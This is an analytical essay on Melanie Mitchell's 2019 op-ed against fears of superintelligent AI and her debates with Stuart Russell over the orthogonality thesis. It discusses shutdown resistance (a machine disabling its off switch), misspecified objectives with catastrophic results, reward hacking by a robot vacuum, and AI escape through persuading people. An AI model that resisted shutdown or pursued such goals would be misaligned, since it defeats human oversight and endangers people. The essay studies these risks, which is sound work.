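# Melanie Mitchell's 2019 op-ed "We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'"

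## Russell's warning and the op-ed that answered it

"We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'" is an opinion article by the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. The *New York Times* published it online on 31 October 2019, and the *Salt Lake Tribune* reprinted it on 2 November. Mitchell was answering Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, who had warned in the *Times* on 8 October that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. Russell worried that such a machine would pursue a badly chosen goal with great skill. Mitchell replied that a machine with general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn, reason and act across the range of tasks that people handle, must have common sense and social values, which would restrain it.

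The two therefore disagree about whether a mind can be extremely intelligent and still pursue something absurd or monstrous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that it can, a view he calls the orthogonality thesis. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997) also gave the usual definition of a superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify, because they are not intellects and do much worse than one person at many things, such as holding a conversation. The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. Mitchell quoted it in her op-ed, and its inclusion of wisdom and social skills is important to her argument.

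### The two authors

Mitchell was a schoolteacher in New York when she read *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asks how minds arise and whether machines could have them. She told Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of x* that the book made her decide to become an AI researcher, though she had never taken a computer science class. She wrote her doctorate under Hofstadter at the University of Michigan, where, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *New book* (2019), they developed a computer program that makes analogies. She later joined the first resident faculty of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems, and in 2019 she was also a professor at Portland State University. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, published in October 2019, she explains how current systems work and cautions readers against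 trusting them too far. She adapted part of the op-ed from this book.

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). With Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,000 universities have used, according to the NZ Herald. The first edition, in 1995, ended with a section that reached no firm conclusion about what would happen if the field succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recounts that by 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. The book went on sale on 8 October 2019, according to CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019). His op-ed, "How to Stop Superhuman A.I. Before It Stops Us", appeared the same day and warned about the methods he had taught much of the profession.

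### Russell's argument

Russell's argument starts from the definition that people are intelligent to the extent that they can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. AI researchers have always applied the same test to machines. Perceiving, learning and inventing count as intelligence because they help an agent act successfully. Machines have no objectives of their own, so their designers have to supply them. A chess program's objective is checkmate, and an autopilot's is to keep close to level flight. Russell calls this approach, in which people set the objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it, the "standard model."

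His first premise is that nobody can write down everything people care about. If a passenger asks a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible, a car that took this literally would drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger then told it to obey the speed limit, it would accelerate and brake as hard as it could and swerve through traffic. With enough corrections, the car would drive roughly as a skilled human does. Such corrections work for driving because the harm is local and engineers can find many of the mistakes in simulators and on test drives. No simulator exists for a machine that acts on the whole world, and engineers may not get a second attempt.

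An optimising machine will often push whatever its designers left out to an extreme value, since it loses nothing by doing so and may do slightly better on its objective. The example that Mitchell later quoted follows this logic. In his op-ed, Russell (2019) imagined a superintelligent climate control system told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and asked what would happen if it settled on reducing the human population to zero. The book has similar cases. One machine, told to cure cancer quickly, induces tumours in every living person because that is the fastest way to run the trials. Another, told to reverse ocean acidification, finds a catalyst that works but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Russell compares these machines' owners to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, got his wish, and starved.

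The remaining premise is that greater ability makes a wrong objective more dangerous. If a weak machine goes astray, its owners switch it off, correct the objective and try again. A capable machine would foresee this and have a reason to disable the switch, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving any objective. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The machine would not need a survival instinct, malice or consciousness to act this way. In the op-ed, Russell compared believing that people can always pull the plug to believing that they can beat a superhuman chess program by playing better moves. He wrote that "we lose" if the machine has the wrong objective and is more intelligent than its makers.

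Russell's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being near. He thought it quite unlikely within the next few years and said that several breakthroughs would have to come first. But he argued that a solution might also take a long time, and he compared researchers who counted on failing to build superintelligence to a bus driver heading for a cliff who promises the passengers that the fuel will run out first.

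In 2019, Russell's case for worry rested mostly on reasoning about what optimisers do, and rather little on observation. His main real-world example was social media. Algorithms designed to maximise clicks can do better by making users more predictable than by finding what they like, and in his view this had already done disastrous damage to democracies. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, an otherwise admiring account of Russell's book, pointed to recent studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers.

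### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell did not propose to stop AI research. He proposed to change the definition it starts from, so that a machine counts as *beneficial* to the extent that people can expect its actions to achieve their objectives, as opposed to its own. Russell breaks this down into three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
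2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

The proposal depends mostly on the machine being unsure of its objective, because it can then treat people shouting at it to stop as information. A machine that is sure of its objective has no reason to respond to them. Suppose an unsure machine is considering an action that it estimates has a 60 per cent chance of benefiting its owner by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of harming the owner by 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner does so only when the action would be harmful, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does better, by its own standard, if it lets the owner switch it off.

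By the same calculation, deferring to the owner gains nothing when the machine is certain that the action is good, and it loses something if the owner sometimes reaches for the switch by mistake. Russell wrote that such machines would always defer to humans, however intelligent they became. That holds only while they remain uncertain in the right way, which depends on their design. Slate Star Codex described one of the difficulties. A machine may learn that its owner values a paperclip at 80 cents, when the owner values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The machine can't learn this by watching if its initial range of hypotheses excludes the possibility, but if the range includes every possibility, it will learn almost nothing general.

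Russell acknowledged in his op-ed that the research could take a decade, that governments would have to require safe designs by law, and that machines serving many people would raise the old question of how much weight to give each person's wishes. He was more confident about the approach itself. Both the approach and his warning assume that designers choose a machine's basic objective and build it in.

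### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes that assumption explicit. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal." A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step toward something else. "Orthogonal" means "at right angles". If one axis of a graph shows how intelligent an agent is and the other shows what it wants, there can be an agent at nearly every point. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

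"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent one that urgently wants to become stupid may not stay intelligent for long. A larger qualification is that by "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, which he describes as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows that there may be objective moral truths, and even that anyone who fully grasped them would have to act on them. His thesis would still hold, because a machine might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp those truths. His definition of superintelligence is broader and includes general wisdom and social skills, so a reader could accept the thesis for a machine that only plans well and still doubt it for one that is also wise.

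The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. In a footnote, Bostrom says that nearly every combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible, but that this does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Nor does the thesis imply that dangerous combinations are likely. That depends on how people build the machines, and Bostrom separately thinks a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build than a humanlike set of values. Someone could accept the thesis and reject this further claim, for instance because the machines people really build learn from people. Refuting the thesis itself would require showing that a highly intelligent machine with inhuman goals cannot exist.

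Russell agreed with Bostrom and did not think the matter needed much argument. For those who work within the standard model, Russell wrote, "the orthogonality thesis is just a given". A self-driving car will go to whatever address its passenger enters, and making it a better driver will not cause it to refuse addresses divisible by seventeen. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, works with any reward signal the programmer supplies. These examples do show that goals were independent of abilities in the systems engineers were building at the time. All of those systems were narrow, though, and his critics disputed whether the same would hold for a machine with the full range of human abilities.

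### The critics

Most reviewers liked *Human Compatible*. The chief exception besides Mitchell was David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, who reviewed it for *Nature*. His review, *Raging robots, hapless humans* (Leslie, 2019), praised the book's emphasis on ethics and its chapter on the misuse of AI, but attacked its foundation, Russell's definition of intelligence. Leslie objected that the definition "reduces this quality to instrumental rationality", although Russell himself all but admits that there is more to intelligence than that. Leslie struggled to find any intelligence at all in the stories of the tumours and the suffocating oceans. The control problem that worried him was how to rein in the people who follow such a definition when they build autonomous machines.

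This is a fair complaint about the word "intelligence", but it does less to remove the danger, since a machine that was extremely good at achieving its ends could do great harm whether or not it deserved to be called intelligent. Bostrom had made much the same point seven years earlier, when he warned against overlooking systems that are very powerful but fall short of full rationality. To answer it, a critic has to argue that a machine cannot reach the level of power Russell feared without the rest of what makes people intelligent.

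Mitchell concludes in *We Shouldn't be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'* that engineers will not be able to insert objectives into a generally intelligent machine. In her view, the machine's objectives will develop along with the rest of its intelligence as it lives in human society, and the values and social judgment "without which general intelligence cannot exist" will hold them in check. She adds that until researchers understand intelligence better, speculation about aligning a superintelligence belongs to science fiction and "cannot serve as a basis for" A.I. policy.

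## Mitchell's case that intelligence cannot be separated from emotions and values

Mitchell reached this conclusion within the length of a newspaper column and cited no studies for it. Her argument has five steps:

1. The machine that Bostrom and Russell fear would surpass every human in wisdom and social skill, and would keep a computer's speed, precision and programmability. Yet it would lack common sense, as Russell's climate example shows.
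2. Human intelligence is one integrated system. Emotions, desires and a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy belong to it, and nobody can easily separate them from the rest.
3. The supposed defects of human thinking, such as emotion and "irrational" bias, may be what makes people generally intelligent social beings instead of "narrow savants".
4. A machine's goals would therefore grow out of its life in human society, and engineers could not easily insert them.
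5. Its common sense and values would temper the way it pursued those goals.

Mitchell argues for the first step by comparing Bostrom's definition with Russell's example. She says a machine can hardly have more general wisdom than any human and also fail to see what is wrong with killing everyone to reduce carbon dioxide. That would be inconsistent for a machine that meets Bostrom's whole definition, but a machine that only plans well could still fail in this way.

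She states the second step as a plain fact about people and offers the third as a belief. It "seems likely" to her that the apparent shortcomings are inseparable from general intelligence, which evolved largely so that people could function as a social group. She writes, "I can't prove it, but I believe" that this also holds for machines in the human world. She gave a fuller reason in *Melanie Mitchell*, a December 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. She said that to predict what other people will do, a person needs some grasp of their emotions and motives, and gets it partly by simulating them. She again said that she couldn't prove emotion was necessary, but that it seemed very likely.

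Mitchell drops her hedges in the last two steps, where she says the machine's goals "will" develop in a certain way and its values "will" restrain it. Both depend on the third step, so they can't be more certain than it is. She also begins by saying that the parts of human intelligence are hard to separate, but ends with the stronger claim that no general intelligence could exist without them.

### Will a thinking computer add fast?

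Mitchell supports her case with a passage from *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in which Hofstadter asks whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answers, "perhaps not."

Hofstadter reasoned from the human case. A person's neurons constantly carry out elaborate calculations, but the person can't load the prices on a grocery bill into them and read off the total. He distinguished the hardware, which does the calculating, from the "symbol level", where the person's conscious thoughts are. He considered the barrier between them lucky, because someone with access to the neurons doing their thinking would be "addle-brained" by the detail. An intelligent program might also have to work out sums slowly, even though its circuits add at great speed.

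Mitchell uses the passage to argue against the idea that a machine could acquire the flexibility of human thought and keep all its mechanical powers. The passage does show that this combination can't be taken for granted. But Mitchell is more definite than Hofstadter when she writes that the machine "wouldn't be able to" reach its own arithmetic circuits. People get around the same barrier by using a pocket calculator, and a thinking computer could presumably do the same. The argument is also only about a machine's abilities, and a machine that was no faster than a person at arithmetic could still have the wrong goals.

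Hofstadter took little comfort from such considerations. In Mindscape's *Melanie Mitchell on Artificial Intelligence and the Challenge of Common Sense*, Mitchell described to the physicist Sean Carroll a meeting at Google about five years earlier, where Hofstadter told a room of startled engineers that AI terrified him. He was less afraid of machines taking over than of finding that "cheap tricks" could reproduce what he most valued in the human mind. A program by the composer David Cope had written music in the style of Chopin, and when Hofstadter tested music theorists and composers at the Eastman School of Music, they could not tell it from real Chopin. Mitchell shared neither his terror nor the engineers' confidence that human-level AI was close, and the meeting gave her the idea for her 2019 book. But his fear poses a problem for her op-ed, because if a program can pass for Chopin without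 having lived a human life, then at least some abilities that seem to depend on emotion can exist without it.

### The forecast and the policy claim

Mitchell wrote in a parenthesis that generally intelligent AI, if anyone ever creates it, "will take many decades, if not centuries". She gave no reasons there, but told Fridman a few weeks later that human-level intelligence was more than 100 years away, and perhaps more than 500. She liked another writer's estimate that it was 100 Nobel Prizes away, because it measured the distance in discoveries still to be made. She guessed that researchers would have to understand their own minds, at least to a significant extent, before they could build an intelligent machine. She added that she could be wrong, and that brute-force methods using big data and huge networks had already gone much further than she expected.

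Mitchell's claim that speculation about superintelligence cannot guide policy rests less on this distance than on how little researchers understand intelligence. But the same ignorance weakens any reassurance, because a government can't safely assume that intelligence will bring good values if nobody knows how far goals can be separated from intelligence.

Mitchell told Fridman that the *Times* editors wrote the reassuring headline, and that she had suggested one stating roughly that superintelligence is not a coherent idea. Her title would have suited the article better, since most of the article is a critique of the concept. She also told him that it was fine for some people to worry about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, although she ranked that threat well below nuclear weapons, climate change and possible pandemics.

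### Embodied cognition and the 2021 paper

The op-ed does not use the terms "orthogonality thesis" or "embodied cognition" (the view that thought depends on the body through perception, action and emotion), though readers who know Mitchell's later work may remember it as an attack on the thesis based on that view. The only bodily need it mentions is sleep, in a list of the human limitations that a superintelligence would supposedly escape.

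Mitchell rejected the orthogonality thesis by name in the Fridman interview, saying that it "didn't make any sense to me". In her view, a machine able to work out the best path to solving climate change would also be intelligent enough to work out that people don't want to die. But Russell and Bostrom were worried about the machine's goals rather than its knowledge, so Mitchell also needs the claim that goals and knowledge develop together.

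Embodied cognition came into the argument in 2021, when Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, asked why AI research kept swinging between overconfidence and disappointment. She blamed four fallacies:

1. Success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.
2. Whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. In fact, programs mastered chess long before any robot could match a one-year-old at perception and movement.
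3. A program has the human ability that its makers name it after, such as "reading" or "understanding".
4. Intelligence is all in the brain.

An example she gave in Quanta Magazine's *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots* (2021) illustrates the first and third. DeepMind had trained a program to play the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. It played far better than people. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, which a human player would barely notice, the program could not adjust. Mitchell explained that it had learned patterns of pixels and had no concept of a paddle or a ball.

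The fourth fallacy she describes matters most for the dispute with Russell. Since the middle of the twentieth century, many psychologists have treated the mind as a kind of computer, with the body merely supplying input and carrying out instructions. AI researchers mostly adopted this picture. Some suggested that human-level AI would need only the right software and hardware as powerful as the brain. Mitchell cites one estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations per second would probably be enough, and notes that on this view no body is needed.

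Against this she cites several kinds of evidence:

- Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures controlling cognition have rich links to those controlling the senses and movement, and that abstract thinking makes use of neural "maps" based on the body. One of them, Don Tucker, wrote that "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition."
- Cognitive psychologists and linguists have argued that many abstract concepts, and perhaps all, rest on internal models of physical things. Part of their evidence is everyday metaphor, as when people speak of grasping an idea.
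- Mitchell says that developmental psychology and other fields add to the case, but gives no details in the paper.

This evidence makes it plausible that human thinking grew out of controlling a body and is still shaped by that origin. It can't show that every possible intelligence has to work that way, because all of it comes from one kind of mind. It also concerns the body more than values. The claim that bears most directly on Bostrom's thesis, that emotions and social biases make intelligence possible, has the least support. Mitchell describes it as "related to" embodied cognition and cites no study for it.

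In 2021 Mitchell reused several passages of the op-ed but changed some of its claims. She had written that human intelligence "is" a strongly integrated system, and she changed this to "seems to be". She no longer said that values would temper a machine's behaviour, only that it was "not at all clear" that anyone could separate the parts of intelligence. Her conclusion includes the open question of how far emotions, objectives, biases and embodiment can be disentangled. She also dropped Hofstadter's adding argument. She quoted Bostrom as saying that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", but left out his qualifications "more or less" and "in principle", which makes his thesis seem easier to attack than it is.

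A talk Mitchell gave in March 2021 offers a better argument for extending her claim that intelligence is inseparable from emotions and values from people to machines. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report of a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute, describes the talk, in which she listed five fallacies and treated belief in a "pure" intelligence as a separate one. According to the report, human learning relies on curiosity, on strategies such as watching where others look, and on aims such as cooperation and imitation. The report argues that it would be too hasty to dismiss these as quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree. That hypothesis is reasonable, and researchers could test it by building systems without such traits. But it would be just as hasty to assume that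 the traits are necessary, and curiosity or imitation could serve many different final goals.

### Raising a machine like a child

If a machine's goals have to develop in society, the machine needs something like an upbringing. Mitchell spelled this out in *Existential risk from AI* (Harris, 2021), an interview with the podcast host Jeremie Harris, who worries about existential risk himself. She said that AI researchers imagine a brain in a vat that takes in data and gives out answers, with nothing like a childhood. People probably evolved big brains to deal with a complicated social environment. She therefore bet that a machine could not reach human-level intelligence without in some sense growing up in the human social and cultural world.

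Russell wanted machines to learn human values by observing people. Mitchell replied that there is already a way of teaching values to an intelligent being, "called raising children." A child must start with the right kind of mind and have a suitable environment and some autonomy, and in time it forms its own objectives rather than passively imitating its parents. On this view, Russell's learner is impossible for the same reason as his climate machine, since both are highly intelligent yet depend on somebody else to supply their values.

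Harris asked about sociopaths, who seem to combine intelligence with a lack of concern for others. Mitchell didn't think they were a good comparison because, whatever deficit they may have, they have emotions and grew up among people. Her answer supports the claim that intelligence needs a social upbringing but does little to show that such an upbringing leads to good values, and she acknowledged that sociopaths can cause great damage. When Harris asked whether caring for others was the essential ingredient, she put more weight on understanding their goals and motives well enough to predict them, which a con artist can also do. Her reasons therefore don't fully support her remark that she didn't believe in orthogonality "at all". Later in the interview, she allowed that a badly raised superintelligence was a possible danger, if a very distant one.

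Mitchell addresses alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, most directly in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a December 2022 essay in Quanta Magazine. She begins with real examples of machines that followed their instructions in unintended ways. A programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards. Mitchell thus accepts that misspecified goals are already a problem in simple machines, but she doubts that the problem would persist unchanged in a superintelligent one.

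This time she quoted Bostrom's thesis with its qualifications, and answered that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a superintelligence with no goals of its own. She also criticised inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's preferences from their behaviour. Russell's proposal is close to this technique. Researchers had used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, but truthfulness is much harder to teach, because people want an assistant to be truthful but sometimes also to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them. In her view, machines would need humanlike concepts before they could learn ethical ones, and researchers would need a scientific theory of intelligence before they could even define the alignment problem. This last condition is demanding, because engineers might build a very capable machine well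 before anyone had such a theory.

### Her position since the arrival of chatbots

In 2025 the *Times* columnist Thomas Friedman warned of approaching superintelligence and called for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Mitchell replied on 15 September in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, accusing him of "magical thinking". According to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she objected that his examples, such as AI teaching itself new languages and chatbots pursuing hidden agendas, had ordinary explanations in the training data. Her target was much the same as in 2019, but she was now disputing evidence about existing systems rather than the concept of a future one. She favoured regulation led by people and based on facts. Tracing a behaviour to its training data explains where it came from,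 but a chatbot that learned to deceive from human writing would still be deceiving its users.

By June 2025, Mitchell had become less certain about what a machine without a human life could learn. In an interview that month, *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI* (Nordell, 2025), she still described AI research as dualist because it tries to separate the mind from the body, and said that social and cultural life is what makes people intelligent. She called the case for existential risk "a house of cards of assumptions", including the assumption that a superintelligence would stand outside society and pursue one goal by any means. But she said only that she wasn't sure how a machine could learn moral concepts without acting in the world. One such concept is harm, which has to allow for a child's painful vaccination. "It might be possible," she added. Four years earlier, she had been willing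 to bet that human-level intelligence was impossible without a social upbringing.

The language models behind chatbots, which developers train mainly to predict text, complicate the op-ed's argument. In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell wrote that these models have no body, no sense of self and no desires of their own. They can still assist or even replace human intelligence in some domains. She argued that their success had encouraged a belief in a "pristine and rational" intelligence free of bodies, emotions and caring, but that their bizarre and inconsistent errors were evidence against it. Mitchell, who had predicted in 2019 that a general intelligence would need emotions and a sense of self, was now using their absence to explain why such capable machines still fell short of one.

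She also returned to policy, with more attention to how people picture AI. People who think of it as a tool may want to regulate it like a medical device or a car, while those who think of it as an agent that might go rogue will favour more aggressive measures, such as limits on the computing power used in training. She had rejected the second picture as science fiction in the op-ed. In the essay she treats the choice of metaphor as something that affects law and research, and says that scientists, herself included, are still looking for good metaphors.

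Mitchell's expectations about progress have changed most. In *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, an interview Quanta Magazine published in August 2026, she said she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could bring AI so far. The mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded her of her earlier remark that machines couldn't transfer their brilliance from one domain to another. She replied that the idea of transfer was hard to apply to models trained on everything, and she agreed that an AI system had been creative when it joined two parts of mathematics to solve an old problem.

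Mitchell described AI as an "alien" intelligence and did not conclude that machines think as people do. She recommended a book that traces mathematical ideas to human embodiment. She also wondered whether success in pure mathematics would lead to wider abilities, since the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 had not. But she did not repeat, in this interview or the *Yale Review* essay, that general intelligence was many decades or centuries away. Her son, a doctoral student in machine learning, was nervous that AI would soon do all the research in his field and improve itself. Mitchell said she would be worried too if she were his age.

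## How Russell and others replied

Russell does not seem to have answered the op-ed in writing. Before it appeared, he had replied in print to other sceptics who made some of the same points. In June 2020 he argued for nearly two hours with the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose objections were close to Mitchell's. He and Mitchell apparently first debated each other in February 2021, on the podcast of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series. According to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), published by his research centre, the motion was that efforts to build true AI are among the "great existential risks of our time."

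Russell argued for the motion. He compared algorithms that maximise clicks to King Midas, and said that AI needed a new foundation, though nobody knew how long it would take to build or how much time was left. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was not a short-term threat because researchers were "far from reaching that stage", according to the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing body on whose council she sat. She was more worried about surveillance and about biased or untrustworthy systems. Russell had already answered the argument that superintelligence was far off in 2019, when he wrote that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution.

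They also disagreed about what intelligence is. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, recounts Mitchell's example of a general-purpose machine that burns up all the energy in the universe to do a simple task. She said such a machine would lack common sense that even humans have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. Russell replied that a powerful system could have either beneficial or harmful goals, and that capturing what people mean by "good" in a single objective was very hard.

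Mitchell took the sceptical side again in a live Munk debate on 22 June 2023. She and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, debated the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark. At the start, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67 per cent of the audience thought AI research posed an existential threat and 33 per cent did not. The sceptics won by gaining 4 per cent of the vote, the technology blog Global Nerdy reported, but most of the audience still disagreed with them. Such a small swing is weak evidence about whose arguments were better.

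### Understanding a wish without sharing it

Russell's main answer to arguments like Mitchell's is that a machine can know what people want without having it as a goal. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), he replied to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that the machine might well understand those problems, but wrote that they "are none of its concern." If the best plan for achieving its goals harms people, he argued, then those goals must have left out something people value, and the machine has no reason to count the loss.

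A commenter on the LessWrong post compared such a machine to a person who learns that her parents wanted her to have different desires. She may understand them perfectly and still keep her own. Similarly, a machine might be very good at working out what its users mean by an instruction but never check whether its basic goals are the ones its makers intended.

The phrase "common sense" can hide the difference between facts and norms because it covers both. It is common sense that people don't want to die, and also that nobody should kill them. Mitchell says that a machine able to fix the climate would know that people want to live, but this doesn't show that it would accept the norm against killing them.

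Russell says his conclusion holds "by definition", which is true for a machine with a fixed objective supplied by someone else. Mitchell denies that a general intelligence could be that kind of machine, so Russell hasn't refuted her, but he has shown that she needs to explain why understanding people would make a machine care about them.

Pinker rejected Russell's warnings without denying the orthogonality thesis. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he said that what someone wants and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". But he dismissed the story of the machine that gives everyone tumours. He said that no sensible engineer would put such a machine in charge of anything without testing it, and that a machine that pursued a single goal regardless of everything else would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

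Russell answered that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a machine always behaves as people would wish. A machine that is intelligent in that sense poses no danger, but engineers still have to find out how to build one. He suggested replacing the word with "superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is very good at achieving its objective. The same answer works against Mitchell's example of the machine that burns up the universe's energy, because the machine would be just as able to do this if people refused to call it intelligent.

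The LessWrong post concludes that Mitchell and Russell mostly meant different things by "intelligence." Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly in pursuit of many possible goals, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendliness or helpfulness, the quality people have in mind when they call a responsive dog or horse intelligent. This explains some of the debate, but it makes Mitchell's position sound more like a dispute over definitions than it is. She also believes that nobody can build a machine with the powers Russell fears unless it grows up among people.

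She has also called superintelligence ill-defined because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell addressed this argument in responding to the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He argued that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call humans smarter. But that would not protect chimpanzees, which survive only because humans allow it. Russell's argument therefore works without a single scale of intelligence, because the danger comes from what the machine can do.

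*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests a wider definition of intelligence, which could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. A machine with this ability could question a foolish order and perhaps resist it, but it might also decide that a sensible one was not worth following. Its makers would therefore still need some assurance about its judgment.

### Three readings of the climate example

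Russell's climate example doesn't explain why the machine decides to kill everyone. How well Mitchell's argument answers it depends on the reason.

The machine may have misunderstood the request, taking the order to lower carbon dioxide literally without knowing that the people who gave it want to stay alive. Mitchell seems to have had this case in mind, since her op-ed opens with science fiction about machines "catastrophically misinterpreting human desires". Her argument succeeds here, because a machine would have to predict people very well to defeat all of humanity, and it could hardly do that without noticing that they want to live.

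The machine may instead understand its owners completely but have an objective that covers only carbon dioxide. Russell defended this case against Brooks, and Mitchell's argument about common sense doesn't refute it by itself.

The machine might also find a plan whose harm nobody foresaw. Harris put a version of this argument to Mitchell in 2021. He took Russell to be warning about "dangerously creative" solutions, because there are many ways to hit a target in a complicated system and most of them would be catastrophic for people in some other respect. The oxygen-consuming catalyst in Russell's book is close to what Harris described. Mitchell said she hadn't seen that kind of subtlety in Russell's arguments, but she called the point "a good counter-argument to what I'm saying."

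Mitchell herself gave the example of Bitcoin, whose developers wanted to decentralise currency and increase freedom and privacy. She doubted that they foresaw the environmental damage from mining it. The example may go further than she intended, because those developers had bodies, emotions and a human upbringing and still did not foresee the damage. A more intelligent machine would presumably foresee more, but it would also act on a larger scale. Mitchell added that simple machines already cause such accidents, as in stock market flash crashes, and that giving autonomy to unintelligent machines was a much greater threat than superintelligence. That is a reason to worry sooner, and it does not refute Harris's point.

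Russell gave Pinker a reason to expect such oversights. He argued that a machine with many goals is no safer than a machine with one, because its goals together amount to a ranking of possible futures, and designers will always leave something out. For example, lists of human values don't mention the colour of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

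Russell also described an exchange with LeCun, who had said that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant an objective like maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago. When Russell asked why, LeCun said it was the wrong objective.

Russell was less gloomy in this conversation than in his op-ed. He told Pinker that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He said there would probably be early warnings, and people would then either find a way to make the machines safe or restrict further development. But he thought this depended on people discussing what could go wrong, as nuclear engineers do.

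### What an upbringing guarantees

Mitchell's reply to Harris, that sociopaths have emotions and grew up among people, supports his case more than hers. If sociopaths can still do terrible harm, so could a machine with the same advantages. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) raises the same problem with her 2021 paper, noting that an AI with common sense and human biases would clearly carry its own risks.

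*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a possible defence of Mitchell: modelling social behaviour may be impossible, or much harder, without some genuine sense of social responsibility. The post denies that psychopaths are a counterexample, because moral instincts vary widely but no known human lacks them entirely. Even if this is right, it guarantees only a little concern for others, which has not been enough to restrain some powerful people.

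Harris also asked what Mitchell would think of a machine that could predict people without having been socialised. In many stories about an AI escaping from confinement, it has to persuade someone to help. Mitchell replied that social media platforms already predict people "all too well", although they do it by association, without a rich model of human behaviour. She wasn't sure whether a better predictor would change her mind. Her example suggests that a machine can gain some influence over people without being socialised.

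Mitchell also claims that nobody could easily insert goals into a general intelligence. She uses this against Russell's scenario, because a machine that forms its own goals will never receive a badly worded one. But people who worry about AI can accept her claim and see it as a reason for concern, since people who can't choose a machine's goals can't make sure that those goals are good.

Mitchell's comparison with raising children doesn't remove this worry. Parents can't choose their children's values either, but children inherit human dispositions and stay weaker than adults for many years, and a machine might do neither. Harris suggested that "raised improperly" might just be another way of describing a misaligned machine. This reply damages the op-ed because it needs no assumption that Mitchell rejects.

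Russell's own proposal also begins from the premise that people can't write down the right objective. He told Pinker about one difficulty with learning preferences. Because human preferences change, a machine that is supposed to satisfy them might alter them instead. Anything it does will affect what people want to some extent, and Russell did not know how to separate reasonable from unreasonable influence.

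### Would a general intelligence revise its goals?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned a complaint much like Mitchell's into a formal objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the usual argument for existential risk to two premises:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. An agent of any intelligence can have any goals.

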